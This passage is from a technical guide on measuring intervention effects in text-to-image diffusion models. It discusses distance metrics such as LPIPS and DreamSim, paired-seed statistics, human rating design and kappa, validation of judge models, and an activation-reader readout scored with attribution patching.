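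Padding-only pictures from FLUX.1 score poorly on both metrics. Toker and colleagues take the high KID as a sign that these pictures are out of distribution. That may be right, but KID would also be high if the pictures were sharp, ordinary photographs of only a few subjects, because the normal pictures they are compared with cover 500 prompts. Looking at a sample of the pictures would distinguish the two cases.

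KID also doesn't account for which picture belongs to which prompt. If a patch gave every prompt the picture meant for another prompt, CLIPScore would fall sharply while KID stayed near zero. A low KID therefore doesn't show that a patch left individual pictures unchanged, and KID can't measure the effect on a single seed.

### Padding during denoising

The KID of 0.01 for FLUX.1 shows only that the text encoder leaves little useful information in the padding. FLUX.1 updates its text vectors while it generates the picture, so it could write information into the padding positions later. To test this, Toker and colleagues repeated the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step. They used CLIP to compare each picture with the prompt and with the picture from the full prompt. In the normalized columns below, the full prompt scores 1 and the blank vectors score 0.

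| Vectors kept | Similarity to full picture | Normalized | Similarity to prompt | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt tokens | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| All padding | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| First fifth of padding | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Second fifth of padding | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The prompt tokens alone fully recover the match with the text, but not with the original picture. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding-only picture had the cozy style but didn't fit the prompt well. Toker and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1 stores visual details in the padding, while the main content stays in the prompt tokens.

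Normalizing is useful here because even pictures from blank vectors had a similarity of 0.46 to the full pictures. But it is still unclear whether a fall from 1.00 to 0.91 is large. If two ordinary pictures from the same prompt with different seeds also had a similarity of 0.91, blanking the padding would change the picture about as much as changing the seed.

### Paired seeds and the noise floor

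Every readout varies between seeds even when nobody intervenes, and this variation sets a noise floor below which researchers can't detect an effect. They can lower the floor by pairing each patched picture with the unpatched picture for the same prompt and seed. If σ is the standard deviation of the score and ρ is the correlation between the two pictures' scores, then

standard deviation of the difference = σ · √(2 · (1 − ρ))

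In Toker and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of CLIPScore for each model and version was between 0.023 and 0.046, which includes differences between prompts as well as seeds. Suppose that the standard deviation, σ, is 0.036 and a patch raises the score by 0.005. With unrelated pictures, the correlation between their scores, ρ, is 0, and the effect reaches two standard errors at about 415 pairs. With paired pictures and a correlation of 0.9, about 42 pairs are enough.

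Pairing matters even more for distances between individual pictures, because pictures from different seeds are far apart even without patching. Prompt experiments also need pairing. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) removed one word at a time from a prompt and kept the seed fixed.

Running more seeds doesn't remove noise in a distance metric the way it does in CLIPScore. A patch's small, irrelevant changes may raise CLIPScore on some seeds and lower it on others, so they tend to cancel out. A distance is never negative, so the same changes always increase the average. The experimenter therefore needs a control patch of similar size, and images from new seeds to show what a large distance looks like.

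### How LPIPS compares two pictures

LPIPS is a distance that compares two pictures through the internal features of an image classifier. It comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both pictures through a network such as AlexNet or VGG, and keep the activations from several layers.
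2. At each position in each layer, scale the vector of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's vector from the other's, multiply each channel by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / N_l) · Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (y_lp − y⁰_lp)‖²

where l is the layer, N_l is its number of positions, p is a position, y and y⁰ are the scaled vectors for the two pictures, w_l contains the weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

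Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (3, 4) at some position in one picture and (4, 3) at the same position in the other. After scaling, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second picture had (6, 8) instead, the contribution would be zero, because scaling removes differences in overall strength.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments to fit and test LPIPS. Each person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered versions, and chose the version closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, color shifts, small warps, compression and artifacts from neural networks. In the standard version of LPIPS, training adjusts only the channel weights (1,472 for VGG) and leaves the classifier fixed.

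Across six test sets, people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. Plain pixel distance matched their judgments 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, while distances based on the features of three classifiers matched 67.0% to 68.9% before any training on the judgments. Fitting weights to the judgments added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on outputs from real image-processing methods. Most of LPIPS's advantage over the older measures therefore comes from the classifier's features.

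These tests support using LPIPS to measure small changes to a picture. They are weaker evidence for using it in patching experiments, which may replace a dog with a cat or move the dog across the room, because the training data included no alterations like these.

### A distance that detects what CLIP misses

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) used LPIPS to study attention sinks, tokens that receive an unusually large share of attention. In a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the token that received the most attention from each head got about 9.5% on average. At every denoising step, they found each head's top token and blocked attention to it. They used GenEval's 553 prompts with paired seeds.

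The mean change in the CLIP score was −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Wu and Summa had decided to treat changes smaller than 0.002 as negligible, based on the variation between seeds and the uncertainty of the average. The whole interval lies within ±0.002, which is better evidence of no meaningful effect than a nonsignificant result alone.

Blocking the sinks still changed the images, and the LPIPS distance was about six times as large as when the same number of random tokens were blocked. CLIP alone would have missed nearly all of this change, and the LPIPS distance alone could have been mistaken for serious damage. Together, the two metrics suggest that the model generated a different image that fitted the prompt equally well.

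The random control makes the LPIPS result much easier to interpret, but it matches only the number of blocked tokens, not the amount of attention removed. The model processes more than 4,200 tokens together, so an average token receives less than 0.03% of the attention. Blocking a sink therefore removes hundreds of times as much attention as blocking an average token. A control that blocked enough ordinary tokens to remove the same amount of attention would show whether the sinks matter beyond the attention they receive.

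*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) also found that the size of the effect depends on how much the intervention removes. In FLUX.1, discouraging attention to the sinks lowered the average score by 0.19%, while removing whole heads dominated by sinks lowered it by 4.19%. Removing a head also removes everything else it computes, so the paper treats these changes as evidence of sensitivity rather than the isolated effect of the sinks.

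### Bypassing the layers of FLUX

In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) used a feature distance to search for FLUX.1's most important layers. They skipped one layer at a time, so that its input passed straight on to the next layer, and generated pictures for 64 prompts. With 57 layers, this makes 3,648 pictures, each of which they compared with the picture from the complete model for the same prompt and seed. They measured similarity with DINOv2, a network that learned visual features without labels, and defined

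vitality(layer) = 1 − average similarity

Layers above a chosen threshold counted as vital. They were spread throughout the network. Skipping most other layers made little difference, but the sample pictures show that vital layers can be important for very different reasons:

| Layer skipped | Counted as vital | What happened to the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | They became noise |
| 5 | No | Minor changes |
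| 18 | Yes | The overall structure and the subject's identity changed |
| 52 | No | Minor changes |
| 56 | Yes | Texture and fine details changed |

Vitality was a reasonable measure for Avrahami and colleagues, who wanted layers for image editing. They edited pictures by copying features from the original into the vital layers, which generally kept everything but the requested edit stable. But vitality wouldn't show which layer controls the subject's identity. Layer 0 scores very high because nothing recognizable forms without it, so its score is little evidence of its role in any particular attribute.

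### A distance has no direction

The same problem affects patching experiments. Suppose the corrupted run produces a red car on a street, the clean run produces a blue car on the same street, and the car fills a quarter of the picture. The table gives invented distances for four patches. The distance between the corrupted and clean pictures is 0.20.

| What the patch does | Distance from corrupted picture | Inside the car | Outside the car | Distance from clean picture | Recovery |
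|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the car blue | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Replaces the street, leaves the car red | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.9 |
| Blurs everything | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Measured from the corrupted picture, the first three patches have the same effect. The distance from the clean picture separates them, and an experimenter can turn it into a normalized effect:

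recovery = 1 − d(patched, clean) / d(corrupted, clean)

Recovery is negative if the patch moves the picture further from the clean one. Like other normalized effects, it becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

Recovery is a strict test because a patch must reproduce the whole clean picture, not just the attribute, to score well. A patch that produces a blue car of a different shape could score badly. The clean and corrupted pictures may also differ in more than the attribute, even with the same seed. Avrahami and colleagues show that adding a phrase such as "wearing a blue hat" to a prompt makes SDXL draw a different dog and cat, while FLUX.1 keeps its pictures more stable. In a model like SDXL, much of the distance between the two pictures may therefore come from changes unrelated to the hat.

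Image-editing studies usually measure the distance from the source image, the image before the edit. *FlowBypass* (2026) uses a common combination of metrics, reporting LPIPS and CLIP image similarity between the edited and source images, plus CLIPScore between the edited image and the new prompt. In a patching experiment, the corrupted image serves as the source. As with SSIM and PSNR, a small distance from it is good only if another measurement confirms that the attribute changed.

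### Masked distances

A masked distance measures the target and the background separately, as in the two middle columns of the table. LPIPS suits this because it calculates a difference at every position before averaging. The experimenter can outline the car with a segmentation model, then average the differences inside and outside the outline separately. A good patch has a large distance inside and a small one outside, although the distance inside doesn't show whether the car turned blue or green.

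The mask should cover the object in both pictures. If the car moves and the mask covers only its old position, its new position counts as a change to the background. Some of the car's change can also appear just outside its outline, because each deep feature in the classifier depends on a fairly large area of the picture.

Masking the pixels before computing the distance is riskier. Filling the background with black or noise creates edges and textures that neither picture contained, and the network may respond to them.

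### Moving objects and DreamSim

LPIPS compares the two pictures position by position, so it is sensitive to changes in layout. If a patch moves a dog from the left of a room to the right, the pictures differ both where the dog was and where it is now. The LPIPS distance can be larger than if the dog had turned into a cat in the same place, although many people would consider the change of animal more important.

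In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed a distance for larger changes such as these. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100,000 sets of three pictures, with one prompt per set. The pictures in a set could differ in pose, viewpoint, color, shape or the number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third. After ten rounds of voting, Fu and colleagues kept the 20,019 sets with at least six votes, all in agreement.

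DreamSim combines the image vectors from three networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one vector f for the whole picture. The distance is

DreamSim(x, x₀) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x₀))

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks so that the picture people chose would have the smaller distance. On held-out test sets, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the three networks before fine-tuning. LPIPS did worse than the best individual networks. The 96.2% isn't comparable with LPIPS's original test results, because Zhang and colleagues kept judgments on which people disagreed.

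Fu and colleagues tested what DreamSim relies on by altering images and checking whether its choices changed. Removing the foreground's texture and color changed more choices than removing the background's. DreamSim was also more sensitive than LPIPS to individual objects and people, and less sensitive to areas such as sky and road. It may therefore understate the damage when a patch leaves the main subject intact but ruins the scenery. LPIPS, especially with a mask, is probably safer for measuring damage to scenery.

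Flipping the reference picture from left to right had the smallest effect on DreamSim's choices. This suggests caution in using DreamSim when an intervention swaps the positions of a cat and a dog, although the test didn't measure the distance between a picture and its mirror image. A detector that locates each animal measures that change better.

DreamSim gives one vector per picture, so experimenters can't mask it position by position as they can with LPIPS. The pictures it was trained on also differed from each other about as much as pictures from different seeds do, while many patches cause much smaller changes. But some of the training differences were subtle. In a separate test that showed pictures for half a second, people judged 20.4% of the altered pairs to be identical.

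### Steering success at equal image change

A distance can also make comparisons between interventions fairer. Stronger interventions usually add an attribute more often, but they also change more of the picture, so a method that succeeds more often may simply be a stronger intervention. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore compared methods at the same limit on image change, measured with DreamSim.

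The experiment compared three methods for adding eight attributes to pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: four artistic styles, sepia tones, a minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain. Each method trained a small set of additional weights for each attribute. The paper's own method trained them through a language model that reads activations. Concept Sliders, an existing method, trained them from pairs of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". The third method used a vision-language model that read an estimate of the final picture at step 6 of 28.

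For each attribute, they generated pictures for 32 prompts at several steering strengths. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each picture had the attribute, and DreamSim measured its distance from the unsteered picture with the same prompt and noise. For each method and attribute, they reported the highest success rate among the strengths whose mean distance was within the limit.

| Method | Mean DreamSim at most 0.3 | At most 0.4 | At most 0.5 |
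|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Activation reader | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

At the strictest limit on how far the picture could move from the original, the activation reader succeeded more than twice as often as Concept Sliders, and it did best on seven of the eight attributes. With 256 pictures per method, the difference of 0.238 has a standard error of roughly 0.035, so chance variation between pictures probably doesn't explain it. At the loosest limit, the advantage is less clear, because the difference is only 0.054, which is less than two standard errors.

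The choice of strengths may account for part of that advantage. Yamamoto and colleagues tested six strengths for their own method but only four for Concept Sliders, at scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If scale 1 gave a mean distance of 0.2 and scale 2 gave 0.31, the strict limit of 0.3 would exclude scale 2, even though a scale of 1.9 might have passed and worked nearly as well as 2. The watercolor results are consistent with this explanation, since Concept Sliders' success rate jumped from 0.19 to 1.00 when the limit rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Testing more strengths and plotting success against distance would show how much the gaps between strengths matter.

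They also chose the strengths on the same 32 prompts they used to report success. This makes all the results somewhat optimistic and could slightly favor their own method, which had more strengths to choose from. Choosing the strengths on one set of prompts and testing on another would avoid this.

A limit on total change is stricter for some attributes than for others. Turning a photograph into a pencil sketch must change the whole picture, while switching to a plain background can leave the main subject untouched. DreamSim measures the intended change and the side effects together, so a convincing sketch may be hard to produce within a limit of 0.3. Comparing methods on any one attribute is still fair, but comparing success rates across attributes would be misleading.

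The limit also applies to the average over 32 prompts, so a method can stay within it while changing a few pictures completely. This could matter for minimal composition, where the vision-language model succeeded on 41% of the pictures at the strictest limit and the activation reader on 31%. In the sample pictures, the vision-language model's version replaces the scene with a close-up of a glowing display instead of simplifying it. Applying the limit to each picture would exclude the largest changes, and asking whether the original subject is still present would detect replacements like this one.

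## Human ratings as the readout and as the check on other readouts

People can tell whether a picture still shows its original subject, and they can spot problems that nobody thought to ask about, such as a dog with five legs. Researchers can use human ratings as the readout itself or, more often, to check an automatic one. Either way, the results depend on how researchers word the questions and which pictures they choose, and raters make mistakes.

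### One question for each attribute

Raters, like judge models, should get a separate question for each fact. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) used such questions to test two changes to image models. One change restricts a color word's influence to the parts of the picture that attend to its object, and the other encodes the phrases of the prompt separately. Each prompt gave two objects a color each, as in "a golden car and a red watch". Raters first answered whether each object was present and, if it was, whether most of it had the right color and whether any part of it had the other object's color.

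Adding both changes to an existing method, Attend-and-Excite, raised the share of pictures with both objects in the right colors from 46.8% to 60.2%. The share in which an object had some of the other's color hardly changed, from 65.4% to 64.5%. The model therefore drew more objects in mostly the right color, but colors still spread from one object to the other. A single question about overall quality would have hidden this difference. The average CLIP score stayed at 87.1, so it did not reflect the improvement either.

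Answers to a question that combines two criteria are harder to interpret. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to keep an unwanted object out of a picture, such as a bathtub out of a bathroom. Participants saw pictures from five methods and selected those that both lacked the object and matched the prompt. According to a judge model, two of the methods removed the object about equally often (71% and 72%), but participants selected 36% of the pictures from the first and 52% from the second. They may have noticed objects that the judge missed, or they may have rejected more of the first method's pictures for not matching the prompt. Asking about each criterion separately would have distinguished these explanations.

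### Blinding, order and undecided answers

Raters shouldn't know which layer the experimenter patched, or whether a picture comes from a patched run. Mixing in clean and corrupted pictures helps hide this and provides a baseline. If raters see a blue car in 4% of the corrupted pictures, 94% of the clean ones and 49% of the patched ones, the normalized effect is (49 − 4) / (94 − 4), or 0.5. "What color is the car?" is a better question than "Is the car blue?", which reveals the answer the experimenter hopes for.

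The order of the pictures should be random, because raters may get tired or change their standards as they go. In side-by-side comparisons, the experimenter should also randomize which picture is on the left. Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026), in *JoLT*, did this for their human raters and tested how much position affected a judge model. Swapping the two pictures changed the judge's decision in 7% to 21% of pairs, depending on the methods compared.

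A "cannot tell" option lets raters avoid guessing about half-formed objects, but the experimenter needs to report how often they choose it. Trusca and colleagues dropped undecided answers when they compared their ratings with an automatic score. Doing the same in a patching experiment could hide damage. If raters label 30 pictures blue, 30 not blue and 40 "cannot tell", the success rate is 50% when the undecided answers are left out and 30% when they count as failures.

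Some raters don't pay attention, so Ko and colleagues added one question whose answer was in the instructions and excluded anyone who got it wrong. The question catches people who skipped the instructions, but not those who lose concentration later. Placing a few clean pictures with obvious answers throughout the session would catch more of them.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Having several people rate each picture makes it possible to measure how often they agree. But two raters who both answer "no" to 95% of the pictures, without looking at them, will still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

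κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters.

The same formula can compare people with an automatic readout. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, collected human answers to 365 questions about generated pictures and compared them with the verdicts of an automatic evaluator:

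| | Evaluator: pass | Evaluator: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 174 | 13 | 187 |
| People: fail | 4 | 174 | 178 |
| Total | 178 | 187 | 365 |

People and the evaluator agreed on 174 + 174 = 348 of the 365 questions, so p_o is 348/365, or 0.953. People passed 51.2% and the evaluator passed 48.8%. By chance, both would pass 0.512 × 0.488 = 0.25 of the questions and both would fail another 0.25, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.953 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.91. The correction makes little difference because passes and failures are almost equally common.

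### The cost of rating every picture

Basu and colleagues traced 70 U-Net layers with 168 captions for objects. With one seed, this gives 70 × 168 = 11,760 patched images for a single attribute. Having three people rate each image would require 35,280 ratings.

Trusca and colleagues paid raters $0.20 for each set of questions about objects and colors, and each set took about 30 to 50 seconds. At that rate, 35,280 ratings would cost about $7,000 and take 290 to 490 hours, before any platform fees. Using ten seeds would raise the cost to about $70,000. A single yes-or-no question would be cheaper, but the experimenter would still have to pay for new ratings after fixing a bug or changing the amount of noise.

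For this reason, most researchers use an automatic readout for the full experiment and have people check a sample. Rating 300 pictures three times each would cost $180 at the same rate. Basu and colleagues used a small sample that people checked, ten prompts per attribute, to set their CLIPScore threshold.

### Two recent checks of judge models

The check by Ko and colleagues is especially relevant to patching because several of the methods they compared change a model's attention features during generation. Their own method computes what the unwanted concept would add to the image through attention, then subtracts only the part that is orthogonal to the original prompt's contribution, to preserve as much of the requested scene as possible.

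Three people independently rated 120 pictures, 15 from each of eight methods. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, agreed with them 91% of the time on whether the concept was absent. On scales from 1 to 5, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.71 for prompt match and 0.77 for image quality. The paper doesn't report kappa. Across the eight methods on FLUX.1-dev, the judge marked the concept absent in about 59% of pictures on average. If the people and the judge each marked it absent in 59% of the sample, kappa would be about 0.81.

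The agreement is good, but the sample is small. The 91% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and 15 pictures per method are too few to show whether the judge makes more mistakes on some methods than on others. The separate study with 111 participants provides some reassurance, because the paper's own method came first with both the participants and the judge. Participants selected 71% of that method's pictures and 52% of the next best method's.

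Hu and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it has to mark its evidence, which the paper calls grounding. Their benchmark contains 801 difficult prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The judge draws a box around each die, checks whether the boxes are right, and tries again if they aren't. An ordinary program, rather than the judge, then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. For a compass needle that should point at the sun, the judge draws a line along the needle, and the program checks whether the line reaches the sun.

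To validate the evaluator, 41 people answered questions about pictures from five generators, with three people per question. They didn't see the generator's name or the judge's answers. The evaluator agreed with the majority on 95.3% of all questions. For 117 questions that needed visual evidence, the researchers also tried asking the judge directly:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 80 of 117 (68.4%) |
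| With grounding | 107 of 117 (91.5%) |

An experimenter testing whether a patch turned seven apples into eight should therefore have the judge mark each apple before counting. If the judge answered counting questions directly, the overall figure of 95.3% would be misleading for such an experiment.

Hu and colleagues also replaced the judge with two other models. The three judges agreed with each other on 96.7% to 97.6% of the questions, slightly more often than the evaluator agreed with people.

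### When automatic scores and people disagree

Koroglu and colleagues developed JoLT, a method for generating very large pictures with many small details. They scored its pictures with nine measures of how well an image matches its text. The rank correlation between two measures averaged only 0.245, and it never exceeded 0.48 for measures from different families.

The researchers relied mainly on a user study to decide how well the pictures matched their prompts. It collected 2,700 judgments on 120 prompts, with separate questions about detail, prompt match and artistic appeal. JoLT had a VQAScore of 0.628, the lowest of the four methods:

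| Compared with | VQAScore of that method | Judgments that JoLT matched the prompt better |
|---|---|---|
| SEGA | 0.718 | 69.0% |
| DemoFusion | 0.840 | 48.5% |
| ResDiT | 0.892 | 68.3% |

ResDiT had the highest VQAScore, but people preferred JoLT by about two to one. Koroglu and colleagues suggest that JoLT's extra details crowd the requested objects and cause checks of individual elements to fail.

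The raters may be wrong, however. Each prompt combined at least four unrelated things, and finding them all in a crowded picture takes patience. People also judged JoLT more detailed about 76% of the time, which may have influenced their judgments of how well the images matched the prompt. The result for DemoFusion is some evidence against this, because people found JoLT more detailed but not a better match. Asking about each requested object separately would show whether VQAScore or the raters were more accurate.

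The team chose its main automatic measure of prompt match because it agreed best with the user study. This measure had almost no correlation with the other eight. Its agreement with the user ratings is probably somewhat inflated, since the team used the same ratings to select it, and a fresh set of ratings would give a fairer estimate.

The measure that agrees best with human ratings also varies by attribute. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures with existing human scores for 2,400 images in eight categories. The table gives the rank correlations. DA Score is based on separate questions about objects and their attributes, while ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's preferences between images.

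| Category | Best measure | CLIPScore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | DA Score, 0.772 | 0.282 | 0.678 |
| Shape | ImageReward, 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.405 |
| Texture | ImageReward, 0.734 | 0.535 | 0.701 |
| Position in two dimensions | VQAScore, 0.533 | 0.369 | 0.533 |
| Position in three dimensions | DSG, 0.427 | 0.315 | 0.339 |
| Other relations, such as holding | HPS, 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.495 |
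| Number | TIFA, 0.526 | 0.223 | 0.473 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore, 0.638 | 0.276 | 0.638 |

VQAScore beat CLIPScore in every category. The gap was largest for color and complex prompts, as expected from CLIP's difficulty with binding. Some of the other differences are too small to matter. If each category has 300 pictures, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so DSG's lead over HPS for three-dimensional position (0.427 against 0.416) could easily be due to chance.

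The images come from older systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. The ranking could also change with newer judges, which raised VQAScore's correlation with human ratings considerably in tests by Ramos and colleagues. A measure still needs to be checked on the attribute under study, because a good result for color is weak evidence that the measure works for number.

### Why agreement can fall on patched pictures

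Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, its positive answers become less reliable when successes are rare. In the check by Hu and colleagues, the evaluator passed 2.2% of the answers that people failed, and it failed 7.0% of those that people passed. Suppose a judge with these error rates scores the 11,760 patched pictures, and the patch really restored the object in 2% of them:

| | Object restored | Object not restored |
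|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 219 | 259 |
| Judge: no | 16 | 11,266 |

The judge's accuracy rises from 95.3% to 97.7%, but more than half of its positive answers are wrong, and kappa falls from 0.91 to 0.60. If the false positives are spread evenly over the layers, the experimenter can still identify a layer that works often, but could not distinguish four successes out of 168 pictures from the judge's errors.

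To check such a judge, the experimenter could have people rate 150 pictures that the judge accepted and 150 that it rejected. This is better than a random sample of 300 pictures, which would include only about six real successes. To estimate the overall success rate, the experimenter would then count each accepted picture as about 3 pictures and each rejected one as about 75.

Damaged images can also change a judge's error rates, just as they can change a classifier's. Ko and colleagues told their judge to count a concept as absent if it "cannot be identified with confidence", so a gray smear in place of the bathtub would count as a successful removal. Their separate quality score helps detect this. On FLUX.1-schnell, one method's average quality was 2.46 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the unmodified model.

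Leaving out difficult pictures can hide damage too. Hu and colleagues excluded a task when the judge couldn't mark the evidence reliably. Across 25 systems, the share of excluded tasks had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the benchmark score, so weaker systems tended to have more tasks excluded. A damaging patch would probably also lead to more exclusions, and scores on the remaining pictures could then overstate its success.

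### Where people are unreliable

People can easily lose count of 23 dice, especially if some overlap. If each rater gives the right verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. But raters often miss the same partly hidden die, and then a majority vote helps much less. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often their raters were wrong, so some of the 17 disagreements with the evaluator may be human errors. Having raters click on each object would make their counts easier to check, as drawing boxes does for a judge model.

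Yes-or-no questions can miss faint changes of style. A patch might make a picture slightly more like a Monet without making anyone answer yes to "Is this in the style of Monet?" A more sensitive test is to show raters the patched and corrupted pictures side by side, with the same seed, and ask which is more like a Monet. If the patch has no effect on style, raters should choose the patched picture half the time. With 300 independent choices, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the test could detect a preference of 60% but probably not one of 52%.

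Raters have trouble judging unfamiliar artists' styles even when the change is large. Besides Van Gogh and Monet, Basu and colleagues removed the styles of Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann, whose work many raters wouldn't recognize. Several of the prompts for Mann describe city streets at night with neon lights. A rater who doesn't know his work might mistake these subjects for his style and say the style is still there after the edit has removed it. Showing raters several of the artist's paintings of other subjects would let them compare the brushwork and colors.

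## A log-likelihood difference read from activations

Human raters and judge models need a picture, but at an early denoising step there is only noise with a faint outline. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's activations. Their readout is the log-likelihood of one answer minus that of another. This is very close in form to the logit difference, but the numbers come from the added language model rather than the generator.

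### How the activation reader works

The reader combines the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a small convolutional network. For a 512-by-512 picture, each block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium outputs 1,024 vectors, one for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid over the picture. The convolutional network reduces them to 64 vectors of the same length as the language model's token vectors. These replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question, and the language model processes them as if they were part of the text.

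For training data, Yamamoto and colleagues generated 500,000 pictures and had GPT-5.6 Luna write roughly five question-answer pairs for each. Some questions cover things the prompt mentions, and others cover details it leaves open, such as the color of the letter when the prompt is "capital letter a". The researchers discarded questions that GPT-5.6 Luna could confidently guess without seeing the prompt or the picture. They trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, and each took about nine days to train on one GPU.

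The table shows how often the answers at step 6 were correct on new pictures, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The third row gives results for a vision-language model that receives an estimate of the final picture, computed from the noisy latent at step 6.

| Input besides the question | Details in the prompt | Details the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
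| Estimate of the final picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The reader's accuracy falls by about 30 percentage points when it is given another picture's activations, so most of its advantage comes from information about the particular picture. Even with the correct activations, it gets at least a third of the answers wrong. A language model given the prompt itself correctly answers 80% to 90% of the first kind of question, so the reader misses much of what the prompt says.

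### From two answers to one number

To study an attribute such as door color, the experimenters generate two pictures from the same noise, one with "red door" in the prompt and one with "blue door". The reader answers a question about the door for each. If a and b are its two answers, and H stands for the activations after block 20 at step 6, the readout is

M(H) = ℓ(a | H) − ℓ(b | H)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of an answer. If ℓ(a | H) is −0.2 and ℓ(b | H) is −2.2, then M is 2.0, and the reader favors answer a by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. In their steering experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues average ℓ over the tokens of each answer, so that longer answers don't score lower just for being longer. With that version, M no longer gives the exact odds between answers of several tokens.

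### Scoring 1,375 components with gradients

The researchers scored 1,375 components: the attention heads, attention biases and MLPs that affect the image tokens in blocks 0 to 20. For each head, they separately scored what it takes from image tokens and what it takes from text tokens. With 16 pairs of prompts for each of five attributes, patching every component in turn would take 110,000 runs.

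Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients. A gradient shows how fast M changes when a component's output changes slightly, and one backward pass gives it for every component at once. The score for component c is

score_c = [w_c(a) − w_c(b)] · ḡ_c

Here w_c(a) and w_c(b) are the component's outputs in the two runs, and ḡ_c is its average gradient over 32 points on the straight line between the two runs' inputs. Averaging helps because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even when the full change matters. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of average to score features for gender, age and race.

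Suppose a component outputs (0.9, 0.1) in run a and (0.4, 0.3) in run b, and its average gradient is (2, 1). The outputs differ by (0.5, −0.2), so the score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. If M differs by 4 between the runs, the normalized score is 0.2. Yamamoto and colleagues left out prompt pairs for which M differed by less than 0.1, which avoids the smallest denominators.

The scores are estimates, and the normalized scores needn't add up to 1 because they overlap. The MLP in block 0 affects M partly through heads in later blocks, which have their own scores.

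### Why not start from the final picture?

A vision-language model could answer the same question about the finished picture, and the experimenter could follow the gradient back to step 6. The trouble is the number of denoising steps in between. Stable Diffusion 3.5 belongs to the family of models whose sampler updates the latent by

x_(i−1) = x_i − h_i · v(x_i)

where i counts the steps that remain, h_i is the step size and v is the network's prediction. For a score S of the final latent x_0, the gradient with k steps remaining is

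∂S/∂x_k = ∂S/∂x_0 · (I − h_1 J_1)(I − h_2 J_2) … (I − h_k J_k)

where J_i is the matrix of derivatives of v at x_i. Every step adds a factor. If each of 22 steps multiplied the gradient by 1.2, it would grow 55-fold. If each multiplied it by 0.8, less than 1% would remain. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, identify this product as the reason that gradients for early steps are unstable.

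Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, where researchers use such gradients to make a model's pictures score higher. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps per picture. The gradients grew when traced back through more steps, and results got worse beyond 10 steps. Capping the gradients' size only partly helped. According to *LeapAlign* (2026), even two chained steps give larger gradients than one. *EasyTune* (2026) found that the product can also shrink, falling rapidly towards zero at the noisiest steps in a diffusion model of human motion.

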